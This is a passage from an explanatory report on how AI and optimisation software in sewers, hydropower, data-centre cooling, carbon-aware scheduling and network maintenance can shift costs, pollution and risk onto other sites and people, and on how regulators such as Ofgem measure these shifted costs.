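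where V is the volume spilled at each outfall and w is a weight reflecting the harm a spill does there. They can also set a separate limit for each outfall.

The sewer control system in Wilmington, Delaware, follows a fixed order of priorities, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Smart Data Infrastructure for Wet Weather Control and Decision Support* (2018). Its first priority is preventing floods, followed by reducing overflows according to local priorities, shortening the time sewage stays in storage, and limiting gate movements. Optimisation also depends on maintenance. Wilmington's system took longer than planned to reach its expected performance, partly because sediment or roots had blocked as much as half of some pipes.

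### South Bend's sewers

South Bend, Indiana, has the most substantial measured results. The city began installing sensors in 2008 and launched automatic control in 2012. Software agents, each representing part of the network, trade spare pipe capacity as in a commodity market, and valves direct the flow accordingly. Staff can take over at any time.

EPA reports that overflows fell by about 70% between 2008 and 2014, or about a billion gallons (3.8 billion litres) a year. The river's average concentration of E. coli, a sign of sewage, fell by more than half. Within the first 12 months, the city also eliminated dry-weather overflows, which had happened 25–30 times a year. Since automatic control hadn't yet started, that improvement must have come from better information.

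The whole 70% can't be attributed to the control software either. Landers (2021), writing for the American Society of Civil Engineers, reports that after 2012 the city spent a total of about $150 million on the control system, treatment plant upgrades and sewer separation. Rainfall also varies from year to year. EPA thanks Luis Montestruque, who founded the company that developed the system, among the contributors to its guide.

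EPA gives only a city-wide total for South Bend, which has 34 outfalls along seven miles of river. That total fell by 70%, so most outfalls have probably improved, but discharges could still have increased at one or two.

The sensor data later helped the city replace its original construction plan with one that costs $437 million less. Landers reports that the old plan relied on inaccurate data and so made some structures the wrong size. The new plan should capture and treat 99.6% of wet-weather flow, compared with 89% under the old one. The saving is real if the new plan works, but the deadline has moved from 2031 to 2038, so people who use the river may wait longer for the full benefit.

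South Bend now has about 160 sensors, more than many cities can afford. *From Rule-based to Agentic* (2026) uses a calibrated simulation of a city in eastern China to test control by language-model agents that need only rainfall records and readings from 13 places in the sewers. Such software could bring optimised control to cities with few sensors, but staff might not notice if it increased spills at an outfall without a sensor.

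### Young fish and hydropeaking

*Hydropeaking* is the rapid rise and fall of a river when a hydropower plant follows electricity demand and prices. The operator stores water while electricity is cheap and releases it when the price rises. Restricting this flexibility makes it harder for the grid to cope with changes in wind and solar output. An optimiser that maximises revenue could change the flow more often than a human operator would.

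When the water level drops quickly, young fish near the bank can be stranded on dry gravel. Schmutz, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Hydropeaking strands and displaces larval and juvenile fish across species*, ran 956 trials over ten years in outdoor channels in Austria, using more than 120,000 young fish of four species. Even when the level fell by less than 0.4 centimetres a minute, 20–45% of larval fish were stranded in a single event. Faster drops raised this to around 60%. Stranding was about twice as common at night as by day, and about twice as common among fish shorter than 17 millimetres as among those longer than 25.

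Repeated stranding events could remove most of a year's young fish. If each event kills 20% of the remaining fish and no new ones arrive, only 11% are left after ten events. The real losses are uncertain because the researchers rescued the stranded fish instead of measuring how many would die. Their percentages also come from a statistical model of the trials, and fish in a river may have more places to shelter than those in the trials did.

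A *ramping limit* restricts how fast the flow or water level may change. A 60-centimetre drop in the river takes 20 minutes at 3 centimetres a minute, but five hours at 0.2 centimetres a minute. The hydropower plant must therefore keep releasing some water after the electricity price has fallen, which reduces its revenue.

The interval over which an operator measures the river's fall also matters. Suppose the rule allows an average fall of 0.2 centimetres a minute over each half-hour. An optimiser could drop the river by 6 centimetres in two minutes and then hold it steady for 28, which satisfies the rule but may strand many fish. Schmutz and colleagues warn that measurements taken half an hour or more apart can be misleading. They also caution against regulating only the speed, since even slow drops strand many fish at night. A rule that avoided drops on spring nights, when the youngest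 fish are in the shallows, might protect more fish at a lower cost.

### Steady weekends at Glen Canyon Dam

*Macroinvertebrate Habitat Dynamics under Frequent Hydropower-Induced Discharge Fluctuations* (Lecrivain, De Cesare and colleagues, 2026) explains that insects are vulnerable because many can't move away quickly. Below Glen Canyon Dam in Arizona, hydropower makes the Colorado River rise and fall by 2–3 feet (60–90 centimetres) a day in summer. Insects lay eggs along the high-water mark, and the eggs dry out within hours when the level drops, according to the US Geological Survey's *Bug Flows*.

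In 2018, the dam's operators began releasing a low, steady flow at weekends from May to August, so that eggs laid on those days would stay wet. Light traps caught 358 caddisflies an hour that year, up from 91 in 2017, according to agency counts reported by Trout Unlimited, a conservation group. There were 34% more adult midges at weekends than on weekdays. Two years of trapping aren't enough to separate the effect of the flows from other changes in the river.

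Argonne National Laboratory's *Financial Analysis of the 2018 Glen Canyon Dam Bug Flow Experiment* uses simulations of the dam with and without the experiment to estimate that the steady releases cost about $165,000 that year. *Colorado River ecosystem response to the 2018 Bug Flow Experiment* instead describes the final design as "revenue neutral". The cost was low at least partly because the operators gave up no water and shifted releases from weekends to weekday peaks, when electricity is usually worth more.

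Neither figure measures the cost of a ramping limit. The limit would apply every day, and its cost would depend on the dam, the river and local electricity prices. The higher weekday peaks may also have moved some of the damage to other days.

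## When does a gain in efficiency move pollution or water use elsewhere?

A gain in efficiency moves pollution or water use elsewhere when the operator measures only one resource or one site, and makes savings that increase the use of another resource or the burden on another site. Data centres can save electricity by evaporating water for cooling, or save water by using more electricity. Using more electricity makes power stations burn more fuel, and many of them also use water. At some data centres AI controls the cooling, so the people who write its objective help decide which resource it uses more of.

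Most of the evidence comes from simulations of grids and cooling systems, and from figures that companies publish about themselves.

### Cooling with water or with electricity

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. A cooling tower sprays warm water into moving air, and some of the water evaporates and carries heat away. A dry cooler blows outdoor air over sealed pipes and uses almost no water. On hot days that air may be too warm, and the data centre then has to run a chiller, which works like a large refrigerator.

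Operators describe the result with two ratios:

*power usage effectiveness* (PUE) = total electricity / electricity used by the computers

*water usage effectiveness* (WUE) = litres of water used on site / kilowatt-hours used by the computers.

Lower is better for both. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and other overheads use 0.2 kilowatt-hours (kWh) for each kWh of computing. Because PUE measures overhead relative to computing, it can get worse when a data centre becomes more efficient. If more efficient servers cut the computing load from 10 MW to 8 MW and the overhead falls only from 2 MW to 1.9 MW, the site uses less electricity but its PUE rises from 1.2 to about 1.24.

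In 2016, Google's AI company DeepMind trained neural networks to predict a data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE) and used them to choose cooling settings. It reported that this cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. PUE doesn't include water, and DeepMind's announced results covered electricity, so they don't show whether water use rose or fell.

*Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid* (Alston, Love and Haider, 2026) simulates a data centre in Michigan whose computers draw a steady 200 MW. It also models which power stations would supply the data centre and how much water they would consume.

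| Design | Electricity (million MWh a year) | Water on site (billion litres) | Water at power stations (billion litres) | Total water (billion litres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative | 3.08 | 6.45 | 4.48 | 10.93 |
| Dry | 4.06 | 0.21 | 5.91 | 6.12 |
| Hybrid, switching with the weather | 2.76 | 3.20 | 3.98 | 7.19 |

The dry design uses 97% less water than the evaporative one, as measured by water usage effectiveness (WUE). The saving falls to 44% when the water used by power stations is included. The dry design also needs an extra 0.98 million MWh of electricity a year. Generating that electricity at gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes of CO₂ per MWh would add about 390,000 tonnes of CO₂ a year.

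The dry design saves about 6.4 litres of water on site for each extra kWh it uses, so it saves water overall if the power stations supplying that extra electricity consume less than 6.4 litres per kWh. Most do. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) gives a range from zero to just under 5 litres per kWh for common types of plant other than hydropower.

Whether hydropower appears to shift water use elsewhere depends on how analysts count evaporation from reservoirs. Attributing all of it to electricity gives 84 litres per kWh for the US. Subtracting what evaporated before the dam was built, and dividing the rest among electricity, irrigation, flood control and other uses, gives 4.3. Alston and colleagues use zero, because a new data centre doesn't change how fast a reservoir evaporates. With the 84-litre figure, even a dry-cooled data centre on a hydropower grid would seem to waste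 a lot of water. Masanet found that differences in study design could change an estimate of US data centres' water use about 24-fold.

The Michigan model probably overstates how much extra electricity dry cooling needs, because it uses the worst published performance for mid-sized data centres. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two real sites in Nevada run by the same company. The mostly dry-cooled site had a PUE 6.4–10.2% higher than the evaporative one, compared with 32% higher in the model. The difference is larger in summer, when companies say evaporation cuts electricity use by 25–35%.

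Better cooling designs can also ease the trade-off between water and energy use. In a 24-month NREL trial cited in *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026), a hybrid cooler cut WUE from 1.27 to 0.70 litres per kWh without using more energy. Masanet says some new AI servers can use coolant as warm as 45°C. Outdoor air at up to 40°C could then cool them without a chiller or evaporation.

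### Average and marginal emissions

A grid's *average emissions* are the CO₂ it emits in an hour divided by the electricity it generates. Its *marginal emissions* are the change in CO₂ when demand changes by one unit, so they depend on which power station responds.

Suppose a data centre can run a job at either of two times (the numbers are invented).

| Hour | Supply | Average emissions (tonnes per MWh) | Plant that meets extra demand |
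|---|---|---|---|
| 8 p.m. | 60% gas, 40% nuclear | 0.24 | Gas, at 0.4 tonnes per MWh |
| 3 a.m. | 80% wind and nuclear, 20% coal | 0.18 | Coal, at 0.9 tonnes per MWh |

At 3 a.m. the wind farms and nuclear plants already produce all they can. A coal plant is running at part load because restarting it in the morning would be expensive, so it can produce more. The data centre moves 100 MWh of work from 8 p.m. to 3 a.m. and, using the grid's average emissions at each hour, reports a fall from 24 tonnes to 18. But the gas plant emits 40 tonnes less and the coal plant 90 tonnes more, so total emissions rise by 50 tonnes.

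The same move would save 40 tonnes if the wind farms had been shutting down turbines at 3 a.m. for lack of demand.

*One number per hour is not enough* (Shi and Yan, 2026) uses the records of 682 fossil-fuel units to estimate the difference between average emissions and those caused by extra demand on PJM's grid in 2025. In January, average emissions were 0.35 tonnes per MWh, but an extra 100 MW of demand caused 0.65 tonnes per MWh. Nuclear plants and wind farms lower the average but don't generate more electricity when a data centre switches on.

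Carbon reporting usually uses regional averages. Under this method, 47–59% of the emissions caused by a data centre's extra demand would appear in other customers' accounts, because the extra coal and gas raise the average that those customers have to report. The demand therefore shifts reported emissions as well as actual pollution.

The true gap is probably smaller. Shi and Yan's model leaves out transmission limits, and in the model coal meets extra demand in 45–49% of hours in January and July. In PJM's own data for a site in Virginia, coal's share is 21–28%. Weighting typical emission rates by PJM's January shares gives roughly 0.5 tonnes per MWh, still well above the average.

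Marginal emissions rates can also be inaccurate when the change in demand is large. At 9 a.m. on 20 January 2025, the next plant in line in the model was a coal unit emitting 0.96 tonnes per MWh, with only 47.5 MW to spare. A data centre adding 100 MW would have used that up and drawn the rest from a gas plant emitting 0.40 tonnes per MWh, averaging about 0.66 tonnes per MWh overall. For a change of 1,000 MW, the marginal rate was wrong by more than 10% in most hours of every month except July.

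*Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids* (2025) found that simulated load shifting achieved close to 90% of the emissions change predicted from marginal rates. This may be because errors in opposite directions can cancel out over a year.

In *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity*, Wiesner and Kao (2025) raise the more basic objection that marginal emissions are always a model's estimate, which outsiders can't verify, because nobody can observe which plant would have responded to a change in demand. They would rather have grid operators publish how much surplus power is available, so that a data centre could see when it could use more electricity and how much it could take before another plant had to start.

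### Does carbon-aware scheduling work?

Carbon-aware scheduling moves computing to hours or places with cleaner electricity. *Reducing electric grid emissions using flexible data centers* (Chen, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test. It simulated the 2023 Texas electricity market in detail, with nearly 8,900 connection points and a 400 MW data centre that could vary its demand between 320 and 480 MW without changing its total for each day.

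| How the data centre chose its hours | CO₂ saved a year, wind-rich site | CO₂ saved a year, site with mostly coal and gas |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average emissions | 10,900 tonnes | −8,800 tonnes |
| Lowest local electricity price | 20,800 tonnes | 6,300 tonnes |
| A method picked each day to suit grid conditions | 42,900 tonnes | 18,900 tonnes |
| Best possible, with full knowledge of the market | 65,400 tonnes | 36,400 tonnes |

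At the site powered mostly by coal and gas, scheduling by average emissions made the grid dirtier, as in the invented example. Most of the researchers work for Google, and the result is unfavourable to a method Google has used to schedule its own computing.

Price worked better at the wind-rich site because it drops close to zero when wind farms have power they can't sell. It worked less well when coal and gas cost about the same, because it is then hard to tell from the price which of them will respond.

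All these effects are small. The 8,800 tonnes are less than 1% of the data centre's emissions calculated from grid averages, and even the best possible schedule at the wind-rich site saved only 5.8%. *Quantifying the Carbon Reduction of DAG Workloads* (2025) reports cuts of 18–25%, but its simulation scheduled individual computing jobs and didn't rerun an electricity market.

Financial incentives can also work against cutting emissions. At the wind-rich site, following marginal emissions saved more CO₂ than following the price, but it raised the data centre's electricity bill by 6%. The bill fell by 13% when the data centre followed the price and by 11% when it followed average emissions. An operator that wanted a lower bill and a lower reported footprint would have had little reason to use the marginal figures.

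The simulation also keeps the same power stations throughout. Over several years, though, a change in demand can affect which plants companies build or close. Chen and colleagues cite research in which short-run marginal rates gave worse guidance than averages over such periods.

### The rebound effect

When efficiency makes a service cheaper, people tend to use more of it. This is the *rebound effect*, and economists usually express it as the share of the expected saving that the extra use cancels out.

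Its size depends on the *price elasticity* of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose new software multiplies the energy needed per unit of service by k, and the price falls in the same proportion. If ε is constant,

new energy use = old energy use × k^(1 − ε).

If the software halves the energy per unit (k = 0.5) and ε is 0.5, total energy use falls by 29% instead of 50%. If ε is 1.2, total energy use rises by 15%, which is called backfire.

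The best measurements come from cars and home heating, not AI. Small and Van Dender (2007), in *Fuel efficiency and motor vehicle travel*, estimated from US data for 1966–2001 that extra driving eventually cancelled about 22% of the fuel saved by more efficient cars. That share had fallen to about 11% by the end of the period, as people grew richer and fuel costs mattered less to them. Greening, Greene and Difiglio (2000), in *Energy efficiency and consumption*, a survey of earlier research, found that extra heating cancelled roughly 10–30% of the savings from more efficient home heating.

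Driving responds much more strongly to road space. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, found that driving in US cities rose roughly in proportion to the length of motorway. The 1.7% emissions cut that Google simulated for its navigation app would still be about 1.3% after a 22% rebound. But most of the benefit could vanish if routing software frees road space and new traffic fills it as it fills new lanes. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens.

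The closest measurements for computing are of rented cloud servers. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013, and later estimates of 0.63–0.94 and about 0.5. Only the oldest figure implies backfire. Electricity is also only part of the price of a server, so halving a server's energy use wouldn't halve its price.

There is less evidence on AI itself. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives an elasticity of 1.42 for AI services, but it comes from a simulated market and so follows from the model's assumptions. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reports that data centres' workload grew by 340% while their energy use grew by 20–70%. Some of the extra workload may be rebound, but demand for computing would have grown anyway.

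In much infrastructure, efficiency gains give customers little reason to use more. A household won't take longer showers just because the waterworks uses 5% less electricity, especially if the saving barely changes the household's bill.

### How much electricity does the optimiser use?

Data centres used about 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, according to Masanet, and may use 3% by 2030. These totals include everything from video streaming to chatbots, so they are of little use for estimating the footprint of a program that runs pumps.

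AI control software can use little electricity compared with what it saves. DeepMind's software cut the energy used for cooling at a data centre by 40%, which reduced the site's total overhead (the energy used for anything other than computing) by 15%. At a PUE of 1.12, a site with an assumed 20 MW of computers would have an overhead of 2.4 MW, and a 15% cut would save about 3,150 MWh a year. A control server drawing 1 kW all year would use 8.8 MWh, or 0.3% of the saving. Even if training and testing used ten times as much, they would take up less than 3% of the first year's saving.

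A large general model needs far more energy to train. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021) estimated that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, used 1,287 MWh. On the figures used earlier, the town with the water tank needs about 4,400 MWh a year for pumping, so a 5% saving would be 220 MWh a year. If such a model were trained only for this town, it would take almost six years to save as much energy as the training used.

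The town would be much more likely to use a model that somebody had already trained. Google put the electricity for a typical text request to its Gemini assistant at 0.24 watt-hours in 2025. A request every five minutes would add up to about 25 kWh a year. A control task might need long inputs and several steps, but at 100 times as much per request the total would still be only 2.5 MWh. The harder question is how much of the original training to attribute to the town, and there is no agreed answer. (Sensors and servers also take energy and materials to make.)

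These comparisons assume that the software saves energy. Pump scheduling often just moves pumping to cheaper hours. The utility pays less, but its pumps use as much electricity as before, and the software's own consumption adds to the total. Whether emissions fall depends on which power stations meet the added demand at the new hours.

### What can the expert assessment establish?

Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) made a broad assessment of such indirect effects in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. They reviewed academic and other literature and interviewed six experts, two each on agriculture, oil and gas, and waste management. The German Informatics Society published the assessment in December 2025, with funding from the German research ministry.

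They organise the risks on three levels. Background conditions, such as weak regulation and the concentration of power in a few companies, make harm more likely. Seven mechanisms then spread or amplify it:

- rebound effects
- path dependencies, where early choices make later alternatives harder
- the integration of AI into infrastructure
- trade-offs between competing objectives
- algorithmic bias
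- effects on the information people receive
- "digital solutionism", or treating environmental problems as if technology alone could solve them.

The third level is the resulting damage, such as depleted resources, pollution and the loss of local knowledge.

This is a useful list of things to check before installing an optimiser, but it can't show how common or how large any of the effects are. Schön and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the interviews as illustrations rather than empirical evidence. One of them chose the literature without a systematic protocol and also coded the interviews. They deliberately looked for risks, and they focused on large deep-learning systems, which are quite unlike most software that schedules pumps or trains. None of the three case studies covers a grid, a railway or a water utility.

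Expert judgement can show that a mechanism is plausible and that people in an industry think they have seen it. Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems if they have all read the same papers. Grant Oosterwyk, who co-wrote another study based on six interviews, also acknowledges in the University of Cape Town's *The hidden costs of AI's data-centre boom* (2026) that such work can map a problem but can't quantify it in any particular country.

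### Where the water stress and air pollution fall

Schön and colleagues conclude that environmental harm from AI falls disproportionately on marginalised communities, while a few wealthy companies and countries get most of the benefit. There is more specific evidence for water than for air.

The strain that data centres put on US water supplies is mostly local and lasts for a few hot days. Han and colleagues project that data centres will take only 0.6–1.1% of the water withdrawn by public systems in 2030. But a data centre's highest daily use is often six times its average, and sometimes more than ten times. Cooling 100 MW of computers by evaporation generally requires 1.9–9.5 million litres a day at the peak. In the last national survey, from 2006, the average system serving 3,300 to 10,000 people had about 2.6 million litres a day to spare, all of which a single data centre could use.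 Residents may then have less water in reserve for a drought or a fire, or may have to pay for new pipes and treatment plants if the company doesn't.

Dry cooling reduces water use in the host town but moves some of it to places near power stations. When Alston and colleagues simulated three large data centres proposed for south-east Michigan, power stations consumed a further 1.5% of the water supply in one river basin with no data centre nearby. That basin was already among the more heavily used. Its residents would have no reason to attend a planning meeting about a data centre on the other side of the state.

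A tonne of CO₂ does the same damage to the climate wherever it comes from, but soot, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides harm the people who breathe them. In the 3 a.m. example, the air gets slightly cleaner for people near the gas plant and dirtier for people downwind of the coal plant. The data centre's carbon accounts don't show who is affected, and neither does the Texas simulation, which reports only CO₂ for the whole grid. The total can improve while one place gets worse, as also happens with rivers below hydropower dams and streets full of rerouted traffic.

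Some companies now build gas-fired power plants at data centres, which puts the exhaust near the centres' neighbours. Residents of Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood in Memphis, have objected to gas turbines at a nearby data centre owned by the AI company xAI. They expect to be harmed, but measuring the harm would require air monitoring and health records.

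## How can the shifted costs be measured?

An analyst measures a shifted cost by comparing what customers, later owners and the environment lose when the optimiser is used against what they would have lost without it. The loss without it is always an estimate. The analyst can measure thinner safety margins, postponed maintenance, slower recovery and environmental damage separately and convert each into money, but the total depends heavily on a few uncertain prices.

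Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, already does part of the work of measuring shifted costs by putting a money value on the risk from ageing network equipment, though it didn't design the method to judge AI. Nobody appears to have published a full account of the costs that an infrastructure optimiser shifts, so most of the other examples in this section use invented numbers.

### What would have happened without the optimiser?

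Simply comparing the years before and after an operator installs the software can easily mislead. South Bend's sewer overflows fell by about 70%, but the city also upgraded its treatment plant, and rainfall varies from year to year.

A staged roll-out is fairer. The operator introduces the software in a few districts at a time, in random order, and compares them with the districts still waiting. Suppose outages fall from 80 to 70 per 1,000 customers where the software is running, which looks like a success. In the waiting districts they fall from 80 to 60, because the winter was mild. The estimated effect of the software is

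(70 − 80) − (60 − 80) = +10,

or 10 more outages per 1,000 customers than there would otherwise have been.

Comparing districts that have the software with districts still waiting for it works badly when the districts affect each other. If they share one reserve and the software cuts it, the waiting districts suffer too, so the comparison misses the harm. The comparison also ends when the last district gets the software. If the rollout takes two years, the comparison will miss most of the wear in power stations, where parts may take two to six years to fail.

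If the software is already in place, an analyst can match each site that uses it with a similar site that doesn't, based on age, load and weather. This comparison can mislead because operators choose sites for reasons that may not be in the data. Suppose a pumping station normally has three faults a year, and its owner installs the software after a year with six. The station will probably have fewer faults the next year even if the software has no effect. Matching on several years of records reduces this problem but can't account for reasons that weren't recorded.

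An operator can also use a simulator to replay the same recorded weather, demand and equipment failures under the old rules and then under the optimiser. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, compared outages with and without better preparation for extreme events and estimated that the preparation could save £200–400 million across the UK over 25 years.

A replay can't show effects that its simulator doesn't model, so a simulator that ignores voltage couldn't have reproduced the Iberian blackout. People also respond to new software and new prices, as Swissgrid's balance groups did in 2026, and old records don't include that response. The replay should cover years that the developers didn't use for training, or the software will look better than it is.

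### Safety margins: how bad are the worst hours?

An operator can check whether a safety margin is shrinking by logging every hour how far the system is from its limit. The margin might be the depth of water above a tank's minimum level, the unused reserve, or the spare capacity a power line would have if a neighbouring line failed.

The log should record the true limit as well as the forecast one. If weather measurements later show that a power line's forecast rating was too high, the operator should correct the log, because the spare capacity it recorded may not have existed.

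Average distance can hide a few dangerous hours. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases:

CVaR at 99% = average loss over the worst 1% of cases.

Plain *value at risk*, by contrast, is the loss at which that worst 1% begins, so it stays the same however bad the cases beyond it become.

In the earlier reserve example, the operator held 233 MW of reserve with its old forecast, and the shortage averaged 34 MW in the worst 1% of hours. It expected this average to fall to 20 MW with the AI forecast and 140 MW of reserve. Suppose the standard deviation of the forecast error is 60 MW in 90% of hours, as promised, but still 100 MW in the other 10%. The standard deviation over the whole year is 65 MW, so the forecast looks nearly as good as promised. But the shortage in the worst 1% of hours averages about 50 MW, which is worse than with the old forecast.

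The worst 1% of a year is 88 hours, and most of them might come from three or four storms. One quiet winter could therefore make the CVaR look much better than it is. Replaying storms from earlier years would give a steadier figure.

### Postponed maintenance

The *repair backlog* is the cost of all work that equipment needs but hasn't had. An operator can shrink the reported backlog by raising the threshold at which software orders a repair, so the measure needs a fixed threshold. In the earlier maintenance example, the backlog measured at the old threshold would have grown by 80 jobs, or $400,000.

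Failure counts are a poor substitute for measuring the condition of assets. *The potential role and design of asset risk metrics* (2025), a paper by the consultancy Reckon, sponsored by Northumbrian Water, points out that England's water regulator had used burst rates as "condition grades" for water mains. Software that lowers water pressure will reduce bursts while the pipes keep corroding.

A backlog also counts a $5,000 repair at a hospital's substation the same as a $5,000 repair that affects a single barn, whereas an asset-risk score includes the consequences of failure.

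### Ofgem's Network Asset Risk Metric

Ofgem's *Network Asset Risk Metric* (NARM) is a score of this kind. According to Ofgem's *NARM Handbook* (2025), all the electricity and gas network companies use versions of one formula:

risk = probability of failure × money value of the consequences.

Companies that run local electricity networks share a detailed method, which the Energy Networks Association's *Common Network Asset Indices Methodology* (2026) sets out in draft for the years after March 2028. In outline, it has four steps:

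1. *Condition.* The company inspects and tests the asset. For a transformer, this includes checking the oil for moisture and acidity. The results give a health score, which puts the asset in one of five bands, as Westpower's *Network Asset Indices Methodology*, a New Zealand company's slides on the method, explain.
2. *Probability.* A model converts the health score into a chance of failure, now and in future years.
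3. *Consequence.* The company estimates what a failure would cost in lost supply, injuries, environmental damage and its own repairs. It allows for any backup equipment.
4. *Money value.* The company multiplies the probability by the total cost and adds up the results for all its assets. Ofgem expresses them in "risk pounds".

Suppose a transformer has a 2% chance of failing this year, and a failure would cost £1 million: £300,000 in lost supply, £50,000 in injuries, £50,000 in environmental damage and £600,000 in repairs. Its risk is £20,000. A new transformer with a 0.2% chance of failure would have a risk of £2,000, so replacing the old one would reduce the risk by £18,000.

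That figure covers a single year. If a cheap repair also cut the risk by £18,000 a year, but only for three years, it would score as well as a new transformer that lasted 30 years. Adding up the reduction over time gives £54,000 for the repair and £540,000 for the replacement, ignoring ageing and discounting. Ofgem moved electricity and gas transmission companies to a long-term measure like this, but kept the single-year measure for local gas networks in the price controls that ended in March 2026.

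Ofgem ties companies' funding to the amount of risk they remove, so the score affects what they repair as well as what they report.

### What does the risk score miss?

The score omits a good deal of equipment. Ofgem's *ED3 Sector Specific Methodology Consultation* (2025), part of its preparation for the local electricity price control that starts in 2028, reports that NARM covers 61 of 104 asset categories, which account for about 75% of spending on replacement and refurbishment. Ofgem's *ED3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2026) adds that some cables, which make up about 9% of replacement spending, may never suit the model because their failures don't consistently follow from age or visible condition. Rewarding an optimiser for its effect on the score could therefore shift maintenance money away from these cables.

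Companies may also buy the cheapest reduction in risk, which may not be what the network needs in the long run. Ofgem considered adding separate targets for different types of equipment or voltage levels. Just over half of the ten organisations that responded on this opposed the idea, and some warned that companies would chase the targets instead of dealing with new risks. In May 2026 Ofgem decided to keep a single target for each network for now. National Grid, which runs some of these networks, wants separate attention for poorly performing circuits that NARM doesn't prioritise.

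The score can improve while the equipment gets worse. Reckon gives a hypothetical case in which a company's risk falls from 100 to 95:

| Cause of the change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Equipment wears out | +25 |
| Replacement and refurbishment | −15 |
| Operating methods that prevent failures | −5 |
| More backup routes | −5 |
| Better response after a failure | −5 |

The equipment is worse by 10 units, but better operation hides this. AI could contribute to better operation, for example by rerouting power around a fault. The gains are real while the software works, but if it fails or a storm overwhelms it, customers depend on the worn equipment. An operator should therefore report the effect of the equipment's physical condition separately. Reckon's impression is that the energy companies' methods cover operations less thoroughly than equipment.

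Changing a formula can also change the score even if the equipment stays the same. In the Energy Networks Association's *DNO CNAIM V3.0 Methodology Changes Explained* (2026), the companies propose 13 revisions to existing parts of their method and rate two as "high" impact. A "high" rating means that the revision affects a large share of assets in several groups or moves more than 10% of assets between risk bands. One of the two would let companies adjust future ageing for climate change, and the other would set a minimum for the forecast rate of ageing. Reckon suggests that companies report under both the old and new methods for a while after a major change.

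Errors in the data are another problem. Ofgem plans independent audits and a new Asset Health Inspectorate, which would check equipment on site. Reckon also recommends comparing a model's predicted failures with actual failures. The two won't match in any one year, because failures are partly random, but a persistent gap across many assets and years would suggest that the model is wrong.

Multiplying probability by consequence also hides the difference between frequent small losses and rare disasters. A 10% chance of losing £1 million and a one-in-10,000 chance of losing £1 billion both have an expected cost of £100,000. The fire that closed Heathrow in 2025 began at North Hyde substation, and the UK government's *NESO North Hyde report government response* describes such incidents as extremely rare. Investigators traced the fire to moisture in a transformer component. An oil test had found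 raised moisture there in 2018, so the failure to act on that result mattered more than any lack of data.

### Resilience: the area of lost service

A *resilience curve* plots the share of normal service that a network provides before, during and after a disruption. In 2003 Michel Bruneau and other earthquake engineers proposed measuring the loss as the area between this curve and full service:

lost service = ∫ [1 − Q(t)] dt,

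where Q(t) is the share of service available at time t, and the integral runs from the disruption to full recovery.

Suppose one town loses 80% of its water supply and recovers at a steady rate over five hours. Plotted over time, the lost supply forms a triangle with an area of ½ × 0.8 × 5 = 2, equivalent to two hours without water. Another town loses only 40% but takes 20 hours to recover. Its loss is ½ × 0.4 × 20 = 4 hours, twice as much, even though its supply never fell as far. An operator that cut its standby crews would lengthen the recovery without changing the size of the initial drop.

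For electricity, multiplying the area by normal demand gives the energy that customers didn't receive. Spain lost 25,638 MW in the Iberian blackout and took 16 hours to restore supply. If power had returned at a steady rate, the loss would have been about 205,000 MWh. (Real recoveries are uneven, so this is only a rough figure.)

The area is the same whether 100 homes lose power for an hour or one home loses power for 100 hours. Ofgem acknowledges that regional averages can hide the harm to customers who suffer long power cuts. It also excludes interruptions in the most severe weather when it calculates companies' rewards and penalties. A storm currently qualifies for this exclusion if it causes at least about eight times the usual daily number of faults on higher-voltage lines. An optimiser that made a network more vulnerable only to severe storms might therefore not lower its operator's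 reliability score.

The harm from a power cut also depends on how long it lasts. Food in a freezer may survive a two-hour cut but not a two-day one. Electricity North West's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long duration supply interruptions* (2025) therefore starts with the usual value of lost load and adds some of the costs specific to long outages. It covers ten types of cost to households.

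### Environmental damage per unit

For environmental costs, the useful measure is *marginal damage*, the harm from one more tonne of pollution or litre of water taken:

environmental cost = change in quantity × marginal damage per unit.

The change in the quantity of pollution should include effects at other sites, such as marginal emissions from power stations. The damage per unit depends on the pollutant and often on the place, so an operator that uses one average price for sewage could miss the harm of moving overflows from a large river to a small creek.

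The price per unit can change as the quantity grows. Taking a million litres a day from a town with plenty of spare water may do almost no harm, but the next million could leave too little for a fire or drought. For large changes, the analyst has to estimate the damage from each successive increase and add up the results.

Prices for CO₂ also depend on the discount rate, which sets how much weight future harm is given. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the damage from a tonne emitted in 2020 at $120 with a discount rate of 2.5%, $190 with 2% and $340 with 1.5%. Some damage has no agreed price. An account can still report stranded fish or dirtier air in physical units, which is better than entering zero.

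### Why does a good record prove little?

A few years without a failure reveal very little about rare failures. Suppose serious failures happen at random, at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in T years is

e^(−λT).

An operator can rule out a failure rate of λ per year at 95% confidence after T years without a failure, if a system with that rate would have at most a 5% chance of lasting that long without one. The shortest such period satisfies e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT is about 3. Ruling out more than one failure in ten years (λ = 0.1) therefore takes about 30 years without a failure. A single failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 47 years in total.

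By this calculation, the Swissgrid autopilot's first eight months without a blackout rule out only blackout rates above about 4.5 a year, which is far more than any grid operator would accept.

Thirty similar operators could provide 30 operating years of evidence in a single year, but only if their failures were independent. Suppose they all use the same software, and it fails only in a kind of heatwave that hits the whole region once every 20 years on average. There is a 95% chance that no such heatwave comes in the year of the test. In that case, 30 clean records would provide no more evidence about that danger than one.

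Software updates cause a similar problem. If a vendor replaces its model every year, 30 years of operation provide only one year's experience with each model. Older records are relevant only to the extent that the models behave alike.

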